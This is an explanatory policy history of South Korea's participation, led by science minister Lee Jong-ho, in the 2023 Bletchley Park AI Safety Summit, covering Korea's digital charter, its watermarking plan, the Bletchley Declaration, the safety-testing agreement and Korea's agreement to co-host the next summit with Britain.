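# Lee Jong-ho and South Korea at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit, and the agreement to co-host the next one

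## Korea's AI policy before the summit

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, attended in person, President Yoon Suk Yeol spoke by video, and their government endorsed the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. Korea also agreed to co-host an online follow-up with Britain about six months later, as The Korea Times reported in *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). Korea already had its own AI policy, most of which dealt with dangers that were not on the British agenda.

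### Why Britain called the summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while in Washington for talks with President Joe Biden. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government said that countries, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. It cited dozens of experts who had warned a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do.

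Sunak explained his reasons at more length on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that only the companies building advanced models were testing their safety, that competition pushed those companies to build fast, and that governments had no shared understanding of the risks. He said AI might make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. In the most unlikely and extreme case, people might lose control of AI altogether, though he told his audience not to lose sleep over that. He did not want to rush into regulation. Instead, he announced an AI safety institute, a government-backed body to test advanced models and research their risks. He also wanted the summit to produce the first international statement on what the risks were.

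The summit's subject was "frontier AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. In 2023 the term covered mainly the large language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. Britain also allowed for including a few narrow systems, built for a single task, that might have dangerous capabilities.

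Within that field, the organisers focused on misuse, such as using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems whose goals do not match human intentions. They left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and existing international forums such as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The organisers wrote that these risks also mattered, but that other people were already working on them.

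The UK government had published five objectives for the meeting on 4 September:

- a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of why governments should act;
- a process for continuing international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- possible joint research, for instance on evaluating what models can do and on new standards;
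- a demonstration that safe development lets people around the world use AI for good.

Korea would later support the continuing process by co-hosting the next summit, but its government had already been working on a different kind of international process for a year when Britain published its list.

### Lee Jong-ho and his ministry

Lee was a chip researcher before he became a minister. He took his doctorate at Seoul National University in 1993, taught at two other Korean universities, spent 1998 and 1999 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and returned to Seoul National University as a professor in 2009, according to the university's *Jong-Ho Lee*. His best-known work is the bulk FinFET, which he developed in 2001 with the Korean science university KAIST. A FinFET is a transistor whose channel rises from the chip as a thin fin, so the gate can control it from several sides and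 switch the current cleanly even at very small sizes. The IAEA's *H.E. Dr Lee Jong-ho*, an official biography, credits him with the first technology for mass-producing such transistors, as well as 514 papers and 86 patents.

Yoon, then president-elect, nominated Lee on 10 April 2022 to head the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology), or MSIT. In *Korea Bets on 'Bandochae'* (the word means semiconductor), the reporter Kim Bong-su took the choice as a sign that Yoon meant to put chips at the core of science policy. Lee took office on 11 May 2022 and served until August 2024. At his inauguration he named AI, semiconductors, space and biotechnology as fields in which Korea should secure core technologies early, as Kim, Lim and Kang reported in *Minister Lee Jong-ho Takes Office at Ministry of Science and ICT*. He treated AI as an industry to build, and cybersecurity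 was the only safety concern among the priorities they listed.

By November 2023, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) was describing itself as responsible for policies on trustworthy and safe AI, in a statement that South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). The culture ministry, however, was handling AI and copyright. When reporters asked in September 2023 which body would coordinate digital policy across the government, Lee's vice minister, Park Yun-kyu, said there were no concrete discussions yet, according to the Asia Business Daily article *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*.

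### From the New York speech to the Digital Bill of Rights

Yoon himself set out the international side of the policy. In *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, delivered at New York University on 21 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, he called for a new "digital order" based on freedom, solidarity and human rights, with a framework of voluntary norms. He named this the New York Initiative. Most of the speech concerns access to data, to digital education and, for poorer countries, to the technology itself. He mentions AI in one sentence, to the effect that humans and AI will live side by side.

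Nine months later, at the Sorbonne in Paris on 21 June 2023, Yoon (2023), in *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum*, named ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA and complained that nobody had yet settled the legal rights and duties over what such systems create. He wanted developers and governments to share information about dangers promptly. He also wanted regulatory systems and strict sanctions for people who broke the rules, whereas the year before he had spoken of voluntary norms. He proposed a new international organisation to set rules for digital ethics, with the United Nations taking the lead.

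Yoon made this proposal two weeks after Sunak announced his summit. Both leaders thought the problem was too large for any one country, but they proposed different remedies. Sunak planned a meeting on the most advanced models, with around 100 participants chosen by the host. Yoon wanted a standing body for the whole digital economy, covering issues from data ownership to digital literacy, but he left its powers, membership and budget open, which made the proposal hard to act on.

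Meanwhile the ministry was drafting a charter. In May 2023 it had promised to deliver it by September, and it wanted the charter to help resolve questions including deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people), copyright in training data, robot taxes, telemedicine and liability for self-driving cars, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Will AI Copyright Be Recognized*. Yoon previewed the charter to the G20 in New Delhi on 10 September, according to the same newspaper's *Yoon Announces Five Principles of Digital Rights Charter*, and set out its principles back at New York University on 21 September. The ministry released the full text, the Digital Bill of Rights, on 25 September.

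The charter has a preamble and 28 articles in six chapters. The first chapter states five principles, which the Korean government usually shortens to freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity, and each later chapter develops one of them. Digital Watch's *South Korea's Digital Bill of Right* outlines the articles. Freedom covers control over one's personal data, rest from digital connection, and a right to ask public bodies for a non-digital alternative. Fairness covers competition, digital assets and education. Safety covers ethical development, privacy, false information and the protection of children, and innovation includes adjusting regulations to keep up with technology. The charter's name for the last principle is the advancement of human well-being, but "solidarity" also fits because the articles under it concern cooperation between countries. Yoon (2023) had used the word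 when he introduced the principle in *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol*.

None of the 28 articles deals only with AI. Article 18, on preventing and managing "digital risks", would presumably cover an AI model that helped someone make a weapon, and Article 28 calls for global governance mechanisms to deal with such risks. Neither article distinguishes the risk from such a model from that of a data leak.

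The charter does not legally bind companies, citizens or anyone else, because the National Assembly, Korea's parliament, had not passed it, as The Washington Times (2023) explained after a briefing by Park. He asked reporters to think of it as a constitution that lays foundations, although courts can enforce a constitution and could not enforce the charter. Such charters usually begin without legal force. Jo (2024), in *새로운 사회계약과 디지털 권리장전* ("A new social contract and the digital bill of rights"), traces them to informal declarations by civil society groups and other interested parties. Korea's came from a cabinet that could draft bills, and the ministry wanted framework laws on AI, the metaverse, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and data to follow. Park expected the AI law before the end of 2023, but in August 2024 the ministry was still announcing what it would put into the bill, according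 to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*.

The charter's timing mattered more for the summit than its legal weakness, because Korea had a finished document to show. The journalist Lee Jae-lim noted in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard* that the ministry planned from the start to present it at Bletchley Park.

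### The October 2023 plan

The ministry set out its working policy on AI safety a month after the charter. At a meeting in Seoul on 25 October, a week before the summit, Lee presented executives from Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research with a plan to make AI ethical and trustworthy. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Introduce 'Watermark' on AI Creations* and Daum News' *Gov't to enhance AI trustworthiness with watermarking* (2023) describe the plan's main parts.

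Korea's policy relied first on companies voluntarily following guidelines, which the ministry would write for particular fields, including recruitment and services built on generative AI. Private bodies would start to verify and certify AI systems in November, with a pilot in December for some companies developing high-risk AI. The ministry defined high-risk AI as systems that significantly affect people's lives, bodies or fundamental rights, and promised a guidebook on them for early 2024.

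The ministry would also pay for research into the known faults of generative AI, chiefly plausible false answers and bias. Both outlets put the budget at 22 billion won, about $16 million, ending in 2027. The Asia Business Daily reports three years of spending, while Daum News reports that it runs from 2022. The shorter period is more likely, since both say the new research begins in 2024. The sum was modest compared with the £100 million Sunak had put into his AI taskforce alone.

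Watermarks drew most of the press attention. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated content that reveals where it came from, and the ministry leaned towards a kind that machines can detect but people cannot see. It would recommend watermarks at first and consider making labels compulsory in stages, after hearing from industry. The companies at the meeting accepted the need for watermarks and agreed to add them gradually. The ministry would also promote international standards for trustworthy AI and bring Korean rules into line with those of leading countries.

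The OECD's database entry, *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), classes the plan as non-binding. Sunak did not want new laws yet either. The two governments differed more over what they were trying to make safe. MSIT sorted AI by use, while Britain sorted it by capability, so the Korean plan covered a simple program for screening job applicants but the Bletchley agenda did not. The announced Korean measures did not include the tests Britain cared about most, which were whether a general-purpose model could help with weapons or behave in ways its developers could not control.

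### Lee's article of 1 November

On the day the summit opened, Lee explained his policy in the English-language newspaper The Korea Times, under the title *Trustworthy, safe AI will provide opportunity for global common prosperity*. He begins with Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in *The Terminator*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He then turns to manufacturing and logistics, where AI was already raising productivity, and asks whether AI is a threat or an opportunity.

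Lee does not return to Hawking's worry about extinction. He goes on to describe the dangers of generative AI that people already use: convincing false answers, fake images of celebrities, and the chance that malicious users will distort facts and damage democracy. Britain had assigned nearly all of these to other forums. The October plan also leaves out extinction, so the length of a newspaper column probably does not explain the omission. In his New York speech that September, Yoon treated disinformation as the gravest danger. The Korean government seems to have regarded extinction as a topic other people raised to open the discussion, rather than as a main concern of its own.

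Lee argues for safety on commercial grounds. He says AI products without safety assurances cannot compete at home or abroad, so the government's work on trustworthiness will help Korean firms export and should not be seen as a burden. This is convincing for faults that a customer would notice. A bank does not want a chatbot that invents account balances, and a certificate saves it some checking. The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A customer gains little from a model's refusal to help a stranger design a pathogen, so competition gives the developer little reason to invest in that refusal. Sunak had made a related point six days earlier, when he said that companies racing to build the best models should not mark their own homework. He too promised that safe AI would bring jobs, but he wanted the government to test models, whereas Lee looked to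 voluntary certification.

The article also lists Korea's credentials, including its part in the OECD's 2019 recommendations on AI, and mentions Korea's proposals to the summit for joint research and a global organisation for AI governance. Lee writes about these proposals in the past tense although the summit was only just convening, so the delegation must have had them ready. Yoon's idea in Paris had been a body for digital ethics, but by now the proposal was for an AI body.

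### The Korean delegates

Britain invited three parties from Korea: the government, Samsung Electronics and Naver, which runs a Korean internet portal and develops its own AI. Ha Jung-woo, head of Naver's AI Innovation Center and one of the guests, said this in a Facebook post on 29 October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Samsung to Attend UK AI Summit with Government Next Month*. Samsung's delegate was Cheun Kyung-whoon, president of Samsung Research and chief technology officer of the division that makes the company's phones and other consumer devices, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver, gov't to attend AI safety summit in Britain*.

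The British attendee list, also headed *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and updated on 31 October, is consistent with Ha's account. It includes the Republic of Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and no other Korean company, university or civil society group. Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research, whose executives had discussed the October plan with Lee the week before, are not on it. The list gives only organisations, so the names of Cheun and Ha come from the Korean press. Ha told Maeil Business Newspaper, in *Naver to attend AI Safety Summit in UK this week*, that he would speak up so that Korea could take a leading role in the global discussion of AI safety.

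## What Korea said and signed at Bletchley Park

Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main document, before the discussions began. British technology secretary Michelle Donelan told delegates this in her speech on the morning of 1 November, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, and said Britain had just published the declaration. Korea may have influenced the draft in the earlier talks, but Lee could not change it at Bletchley Park.

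### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers more than frontier AI. Its early paragraphs deal with human rights, bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content, all of which the governments call critically important. It then turns to the most advanced models, where the governments, like the British organisers, see substantial risks from misuse and loss of control. Both risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

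The governments worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making disinformation worse. They acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and the governments did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

The signatories agreed that whoever develops unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems has a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other measures. They encouraged, but did not require, companies to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. They set no threshold above which a model counts as dangerous, specified no test that it has to pass, and appointed nobody to check compliance.

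The paragraph on regulation is looser still. Countries should "consider the importance" of an approach that favours innovation and is proportionate to the risks, and they may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws. This suited Korea, which could keep sorting AI systems by use, as in its October plan, without contradicting anything it had endorsed.

The governments also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, to give policymakers the best available evidence. The network was to draw on existing and new collaborations. The governments did not settle who would run or pay for it.

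Korea's endorsement was therefore a political commitment. It did not oblige Korea to pass a law, spend money or test any particular model. Korea agreed to help other countries identify the risks of frontier AI and build a shared scientific understanding of them. It also agreed to develop its own policies in response, but the governments undertook to act on the risks only "as appropriate".

Still, the Declaration went beyond the science ministry's domestic policy in one respect. It lists evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools and public-sector expertise among the things national policies should include, whereas the October plan had left verification to private bodies. By endorsing the Declaration, Korea accepted, at least in principle, that governments needed their own testing expertise.

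### Lee's speech on what policymakers should do

The morning sessions on 1 November covered risks, and the afternoon sessions covered what developers, policymakers and scientists should do about them. Lee gave a keynote speech on the role of policymakers. No full text appears to be public, so the speech is known only through the ministry and the press. The Korea Times published the fullest report.

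According to that report, Lee told the session that governments must ensure that AI is adequately reliable and safe "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology". He presented the Digital Bill of Rights as a set of national principles that also outlined a universal digital order. He also called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, arguing that countries should discuss such matters internationally.

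His condition about not hindering development is the most revealing part. Taken literally, it would rule out a test for dangerous capabilities that delayed a model's release by three months. Lee probably meant only that governments should not burden companies more than safety requires. But he did put the limit on safety rather than on development, and this was not a translation error. According to an account South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a week later, the delegation also told other governments in bilateral meetings that Korea favoured minimal regulation, so as not to hold back the industry's growth.

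Those meetings were with the European Union, Britain, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, as well as the UN and the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for AI research. The Koreans used them partly to review scientific cooperation with each partner and to ask for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo. Lee also argued at the summit for AI chips that use less power, to reduce AI's electricity consumption and carbon emissions. This subject was close to his own research but had little to do with the British programme.

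Britain published a summary of each of the first day's roundtables in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The sixth roundtable, on what national policymakers should do, matches the topic of Lee's speech. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, chaired it. The summary does not attribute views to speakers, so readers cannot tell from it which points came from Lee or whether anyone disagreed with him.

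Much of it is compatible with his position. The participants wanted a proportionate approach that addressed existing harms as well as misuse and loss of control, and they wanted governments to narrow the digital divide through education and skills. But they saw the relation between safety and growth differently. They thought regulation need not conflict with innovation and could encourage it through product safety laws or sandboxes (schemes in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision). Lee had come close to this view in his newspaper article that day, where he argued that safety would help Korean firms to export. In the speech, as reported, he treated safety more as something to fit around development.

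Neither the summary nor the points from the seventh roundtable, on the international community, mention his proposal for a UN organisation. Participants in that roundtable thought that countries could pursue their priorities in a range of forums and should make sure the various initiatives complemented one another. The Declaration takes the same approach, referring to existing forums five times and proposing no new organisation. Korea had thus endorsed, on the same day, a text that relied largely on existing institutions and further summits.

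### Yoon's video remarks

Yoon spoke at a meeting of a smaller group of leaders on 2 November. He joined by video from his residence in Seoul, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *AI Safety Summit adopts declaration on addressing AI risks* (2023). The other participants included Sunak, the American vice president Kamala Harris, the Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida and the UN secretary-general António Guterres.

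Yoon began with the benefits of generative AI for daily life and industrial productivity, then warned that the digital divide was worsening economic inequality and that rapidly growing disinformation could "undermine our freedom and threaten democratic systems such as elections" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He wanted everyone to have a fair chance to compete and innovate, and all of society to share the benefits of digital technology. He cited the Digital Bill of Rights as a statement of the values that should guide this.

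He also promised that Korea would host an AI Global Forum to support the creation of an international organisation within the UN, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*. Korea would work closely with an "AI Safety Network" proposed at the summit, and with the AI advisory body the UN had launched in October. Yoon's office did not explain what the network was, but he probably meant the research network in the Declaration.

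No transcript of these remarks seems to be public either. The newspapers all relied on the presidential office, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and their translations differ in meaning. In Korea JoongAng Daily's version, the digital divide "is worsening" economic inequality, while in Maeil Business Newspaper's it "can worsen" it. Lee Jung-joo (2023), in *Yoon says fake news threatens freedom, elections at AI Safety Summit*, describes a UN organisation as already launched, although Yoon was promising to help create one. The foreign ministry did publish an English translation of his speech at the AI Seoul Summit the following May, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

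Yoon does not discuss biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control in any of the reports. The closest he came was a general statement that digital technology must not threaten the safety of individuals and society. He may have said more than his office passed on, but it presumably publicised what it thought most important.

### Safety testing and the science report

Korea joined a second, smaller agreement on 2 November. Britain published it as *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair on governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. It lists Korea alongside Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union.

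China is missing, although it had endorsed the Declaration the day before. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the participants as "like-minded governments". According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, was at Bletchley Park that day and attended closed-door meetings of government leaders, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. Absence from the venue therefore cannot be the reason, but it is less clear whether the hosts left China out or China declined to join.

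The statement also lists ten developers: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None of them is Korean. Samsung and Naver attended the summit but are not on the list, and Britain did not explain why.

In the agreement, governments recognised their growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. The tests should cover dangers to national security and public safety, and capabilities that could cause significant harm to society. Governments planned to share the results, when safe, with other countries where companies would deploy the model. They also planned, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public testing capability and safety research. Joint work would include exchanging staff and developing common methods and, in time,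 shared standards.

This arrangement put Korea in an awkward position. Its companies were building large models, and it would be responsible for making sure that any reaching the frontier were evaluated. But no Korean developer was on the list, so its more immediate interest was as a country where people used American models. For those models, it would depend largely on what the United States and Britain chose to share. Governments of countries where a model was deployed remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, so Korea could still run its own tests if it built the means to do so. At a briefing in Seoul on 7 November, Lee said his ministry would study a safety testing framework and an AI safety institute, which he described as new items that had come out of the summit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*.

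The agreement on testing was weaker than the UK government suggested. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the government wrote that countries and companies had agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. In the testing statement itself, governments mostly "recognise" principles or "plan" actions, subject to local law, and no company promises to withhold a model that fails a test.

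Korea and the other countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and announced that every country had committed to nominate experts. This commitment was small but more definite than almost anything in the Declaration.

### How far Korea's concerns matched the summit's

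Korea's two speakers spent much of their time on subjects outside the focus of Britain's agenda. Yoon made misinformation one of his main warnings, though Britain had left it largely to other forums. Korea also raised inequality, which was hardly a frontier risk as Britain used the term.

The discussions at Bletchley Park, however, were broader than the agenda. According to the UK government's summary, participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but also had substantive discussions about wider social harms. Some suggested that these harms might also urgently threaten democracy, human rights and equality, and several raised the danger that people would soon use models to interfere in elections. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but noted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on present ones. The government's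 account of the first day's roundtable on AI in society went further, calling the risks from known frontier systems "an existential threat to democracy".

The Chair's Summary mentions Korea by name. It lists Korea's "New Digital Order" proposal, the international side of Yoon's digital policy, among the initiatives that participants mentioned, along with China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the African Union's work on a continental AI strategy. The listing is little evidence of wider support, because the hosts did not say that anyone else had taken up the proposal.

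Korea contributed less on misuse and loss of control. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the roundtable on loss of control, where participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. They considered tighter restrictions on some frontier development, and potentially even a pause. No published account records a Korean delegate taking a position on any of this. A Korea Herald editorial, *Strengthen AI safety* (2023), gave a plausible reason, which was that Korea was only beginning to understand the dangers of frontier AI and to form basic ideas about countermeasures. It also complained that the government still lacked specific rules against voice deepfakes, which criminals were already using to defraud banks and their customers.

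Korea's preference for light regulation was consistent with the wording of the Declaration and with Sunak's reluctance to legislate. It was much less consistent with the more ambitious ideas that participants left for later meetings. According to the UK government, several participants thought that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation. Some suggested that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and that models should have to pass through "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. Any of these measures would hinder development to some degree, and it is hard to see how Lee could have supported them on the terms he set out in his speech.

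### The criticism that the Declaration was not binding

Critics of the Declaration objected mainly that it had no binding force. Maeil Business Newspaper reported this objection in Korea. In Britain, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the opposition's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, responded by calling for binding requirements on companies that develop powerful AI. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper published in October, before the summit, had classed as "insufficient" a summit that produced only voluntary measures and failed to address extinction. For an "adequate" result, governments would have had to acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the scaling of frontier models. The Declaration falls well short of that, since it refers to catastrophic harm rather than extinction and sets no limits.

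In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Donelan defended the agreement as "an important first step". That view has considerable merit. Sunak had announced the summit less than five months earlier, no global standards for regulating AI existed, and the United States and China were very unlikely to accept binding obligations in that time. A weak text that both endorsed at least gave later negotiators some agreed language about catastrophic risk.

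But a first step is worth much less if no second one follows. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the British government took a small step in February 2024 by accepting that binding requirements for highly capable general-purpose systems might become necessary. Internationally, progress was slower. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still lists the Declaration and the documents from later meetings among the summits' "voluntary outcomes". In December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, with American and Chinese support.

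The Korean government had little reason to object to a voluntary text, since its own charter and October plan were voluntary too. *The Korea Herald* welcomed the summit as a step forward in its editorial "Strengthen AI safety", but also urged the government to work with lawmakers on AI bills long stuck in the National Assembly.

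## The agreement to co-host the next summit

On the morning of 1 November, Donelan told delegates in her opening speech that the next summit would be "hosted by the Republic of Korea" in six months' time, and that France would host another in a year. The UK government said in a press release the same day that Korea would "co-host a mini virtual summit" within six months, and that France would hold the next in-person summit a year later. Delegates who had heard only Donelan's speech might have expected the Korean summit to be in person.

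The British government went on using both descriptions. Its Chair's Summary first refers to the next summits as "hosted by the Republic of Korea and France", but on the last page reports that participants welcomed Korea's agreement to co-host a mini virtual summit. Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, used the more modest wording in his statement to the House of Commons on 9 November, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Lee's ministry used that wording too, so it is probably the better guide to what Korea had accepted.

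The British government did not name Korea's co-host in any of these texts. Lee did so in his closing remarks on the first day. "We are pleased to co-host the mini-summit with the U.K.," he said, according to The Korea Times, and he promised that Korea would contribute responsibly to discussions of a global order for the safe use of AI.

### Why the French meeting was both second and third

The two descriptions led news outlets to number the summits differently. A Reuters report based on Donelan's speech, which The Korea Times published as *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), described Korea's meeting as the next summit and the French one as the "third gathering". Two days later, Maeil Business Newspaper reported that Korea would host a mini virtual summit in May 2024 and that the second summit would be in France. Reuters counted every meeting, while Maeil Business Newspaper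 counted only the full-sized ones, and both were reasonable readings of what Britain had announced.

In the account that South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on 8 November, the Korean science ministry, MSIT, called the online meeting "the next AI Safety Summit" and said in the same statement that the meeting would be used to discuss agenda items for "the second summit", meaning the French one.

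By May 2024 most people counted Korea's meeting as the second summit. *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article carried by Daum News, did so too. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also counted it as the second and France's as the third, although it still called the Seoul event a "mini summit". By then ministers were meeting in person in Seoul, which made the event hard to leave out.

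### An announcement without a signed text

Korea and Britain do not seem to have signed a co-hosting agreement at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments say only that they look forward to meeting again in 2024, and they name no host. On 2 November, Korea and Britain had publicly promised to hold an online meeting in about six months, but they had not announced a date, an agenda, a guest list, or how they would divide the costs and the chairing. The British government said that further details would follow "in due course".

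The missing details mattered because a summit host has a good deal of power. Britain had chosen the guests and the subject at Bletchley Park, and Korea might have expected to do the same as sole host, but co-hosts have to agree on these choices. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) use Seoul as their example of joint hosting in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They think joint hosting spreads costs and provides continuity between meetings, but takes more coordination and can end in deadlock if the hosts disagree. Korea was taking over after only one summit, so the continuity was probably worth the loss of control.

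### How Korea was chosen

No public record explains why Korea got the role. Neither government appears to have published selection criteria, said whether other countries were interested, or disclosed when Britain and Korea first discussed it. The timing shows that they settled the matter before the summit began. Donelan announced it in her opening speech, and the press release carried prepared statements from the Korean government and the French presidency.

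Velasco and colleagues call the selection of hosts for the series "an ad hoc process". Their description carries some weight because one of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's AI adviser and helped lead the British preparations for Seoul. They recommend that countries bid for the role, that it rotate between regions, and that members choose each host two years in advance, whereas Korea had less than seven months' notice.

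The day before the Seoul meeting opened on 21 May 2024, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, said that hosting it showed that the world had recognised Yoon's digital initiatives and the strength of Korean technology companies, Daum News reported. Wang was speaking for the presidential office about its own government's success, and did not say that Britain had given either reason for co-hosting with South Korea.

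Other explanations are at least as plausible, though they are guesswork. Korea had co-hosted a summit on military uses of AI with the Netherlands in February 2023, so its officials had recent practice at this kind of diplomacy. Yoon was also due in London on a state visit three weeks after Bletchley Park, and a joint summit would have been convenient for the two governments to agree on while they prepared for the visit.

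In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, written soon after the summit, Michael Frank called Korea and France "credible stewards of international AI governance" because both firmly defended global norms and the rules-based international order. He gave three further reasons to expect a larger role for France, including the rise of the AI company Mistral, but none specific to Korea. His judgement of Korea therefore rests on its general diplomatic reputation and is little evidence of its expertise in AI safety. Frank also expected Korea and France to be as free as Britain had been to shape an agenda around their national goals.

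### Lee's account of the agreement

The Korean government presented the agreement as a mark of status. In the British press release, its spokesperson said Lee was "delighted" and called Korea a world leader in technologies like AI. A week later, MSIT described Korea in a subheading of its statement as "becoming a global leader in normative discussions on AI".

The ministry said that Korea, as co-host of the next summit, had delivered both opening and closing statements at the ministerial meeting, and that this had highlighted its standing as a "global powerhouse" in very large AI models. The Korea Times also reported the closing speech but did not mention an opening one. Summits normally give the next host a closing speech as a courtesy, so it is weak evidence of how the other delegates rated Korean AI.

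MSIT said the online meeting would be an interim review of what governments had done since Bletchley Park and would prepare the agenda for France. CSIS also saw it as a progress check that would inform the French summit. There was little to check, however, because the Bletchley Declaration set no deadlines. A review in May could look mainly at the first version of Bengio's science report, the new safety institutes, and whether companies were letting governments test their models.

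Lee explained all this to reporters at the government complex in Seoul on 7 November. He said he felt a "heavy responsibility" now that Korea would lead the next gathering of the main figures in the global AI debate. His ministry would prepare for it with the foreign ministry and others, he said. He wanted Korea to be at the centre of international discussions on AI norms, according to Asia Business Daily.

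He also described how other delegations had treated Korea once they knew of its new role. The ministry reported many requests for meetings after the midpoint of the summit, and said these countries hoped Korea would show leadership and look for additional agenda items. It said its bilateral meetings had produced commitments to cooperate on policy, but not what any partner had committed to. It counted a visit to the Alan Turing Institute, where the two sides discussed joint research, as an important achievement. These are all the ministry's descriptions of its own trip. Governments probably did seek out the next host, as delegations do at summits, but the requests are weak evidence that they wanted Korea's ideas in particular.

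When other countries asked for new agenda items, Lee put forward his proposal for low-power AI chips. The ministry said many delegates responded with "significant interest and support", but it did not name them.

The proposal suited Korea, whose large chip industry would gain from demand for more efficient products. Governments could also cooperate on it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI was. But efficient chips do not make it harder to use a model to make a weapon, and cheaper computing may even make powerful models easier to build.

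Lee had promised to study a safety testing framework and a safety institute, but he gave no budget or date for either. He spoke only of careful deliberation and extensive consultation with the private sector. Sunak and Harris had both presented plans for safety institutes at the summit, which gave him two models to look at.

### The Downing Street Accord

Yoon and Sunak included the co-hosting plan in *The Downing Street Accord*, which they signed on 22 November during Yoon's state visit. The accord covers the whole relationship between the two countries, from North Korean missiles to offshore wind. In it, the two leaders say that Britain and Korea "will also endeavour" to work together on the international governance of AI, including by "co-hosting a mini, virtual Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit".

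This commitment is weak, because the two countries promised only to try. The two leaders also describe the whole Accord as "a political document", so neither country could have taken the other to court over a cancelled summit. The Accord adds no date or agenda to what Britain had announced three weeks earlier. The sentence about the summit is in the chapter on prosperity and economic security, among paragraphs on digital infrastructure and trade, rather than in the chapter on international order.

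Elsewhere in the Accord, the two governments planned to cooperate on AI through joint research, exchanges of policy information and a "civil cooperation network", all under a new Digital Partnership that also covers semiconductors, telecoms and cybersecurity. They recognised a need for global norms and technical standards that would promote innovation while minimising risks. Britain welcomed Korea's plan to host the next summit on responsible military use of AI in Seoul in 2024, and both governments affirmed that any military use should comply with international humanitarian law.

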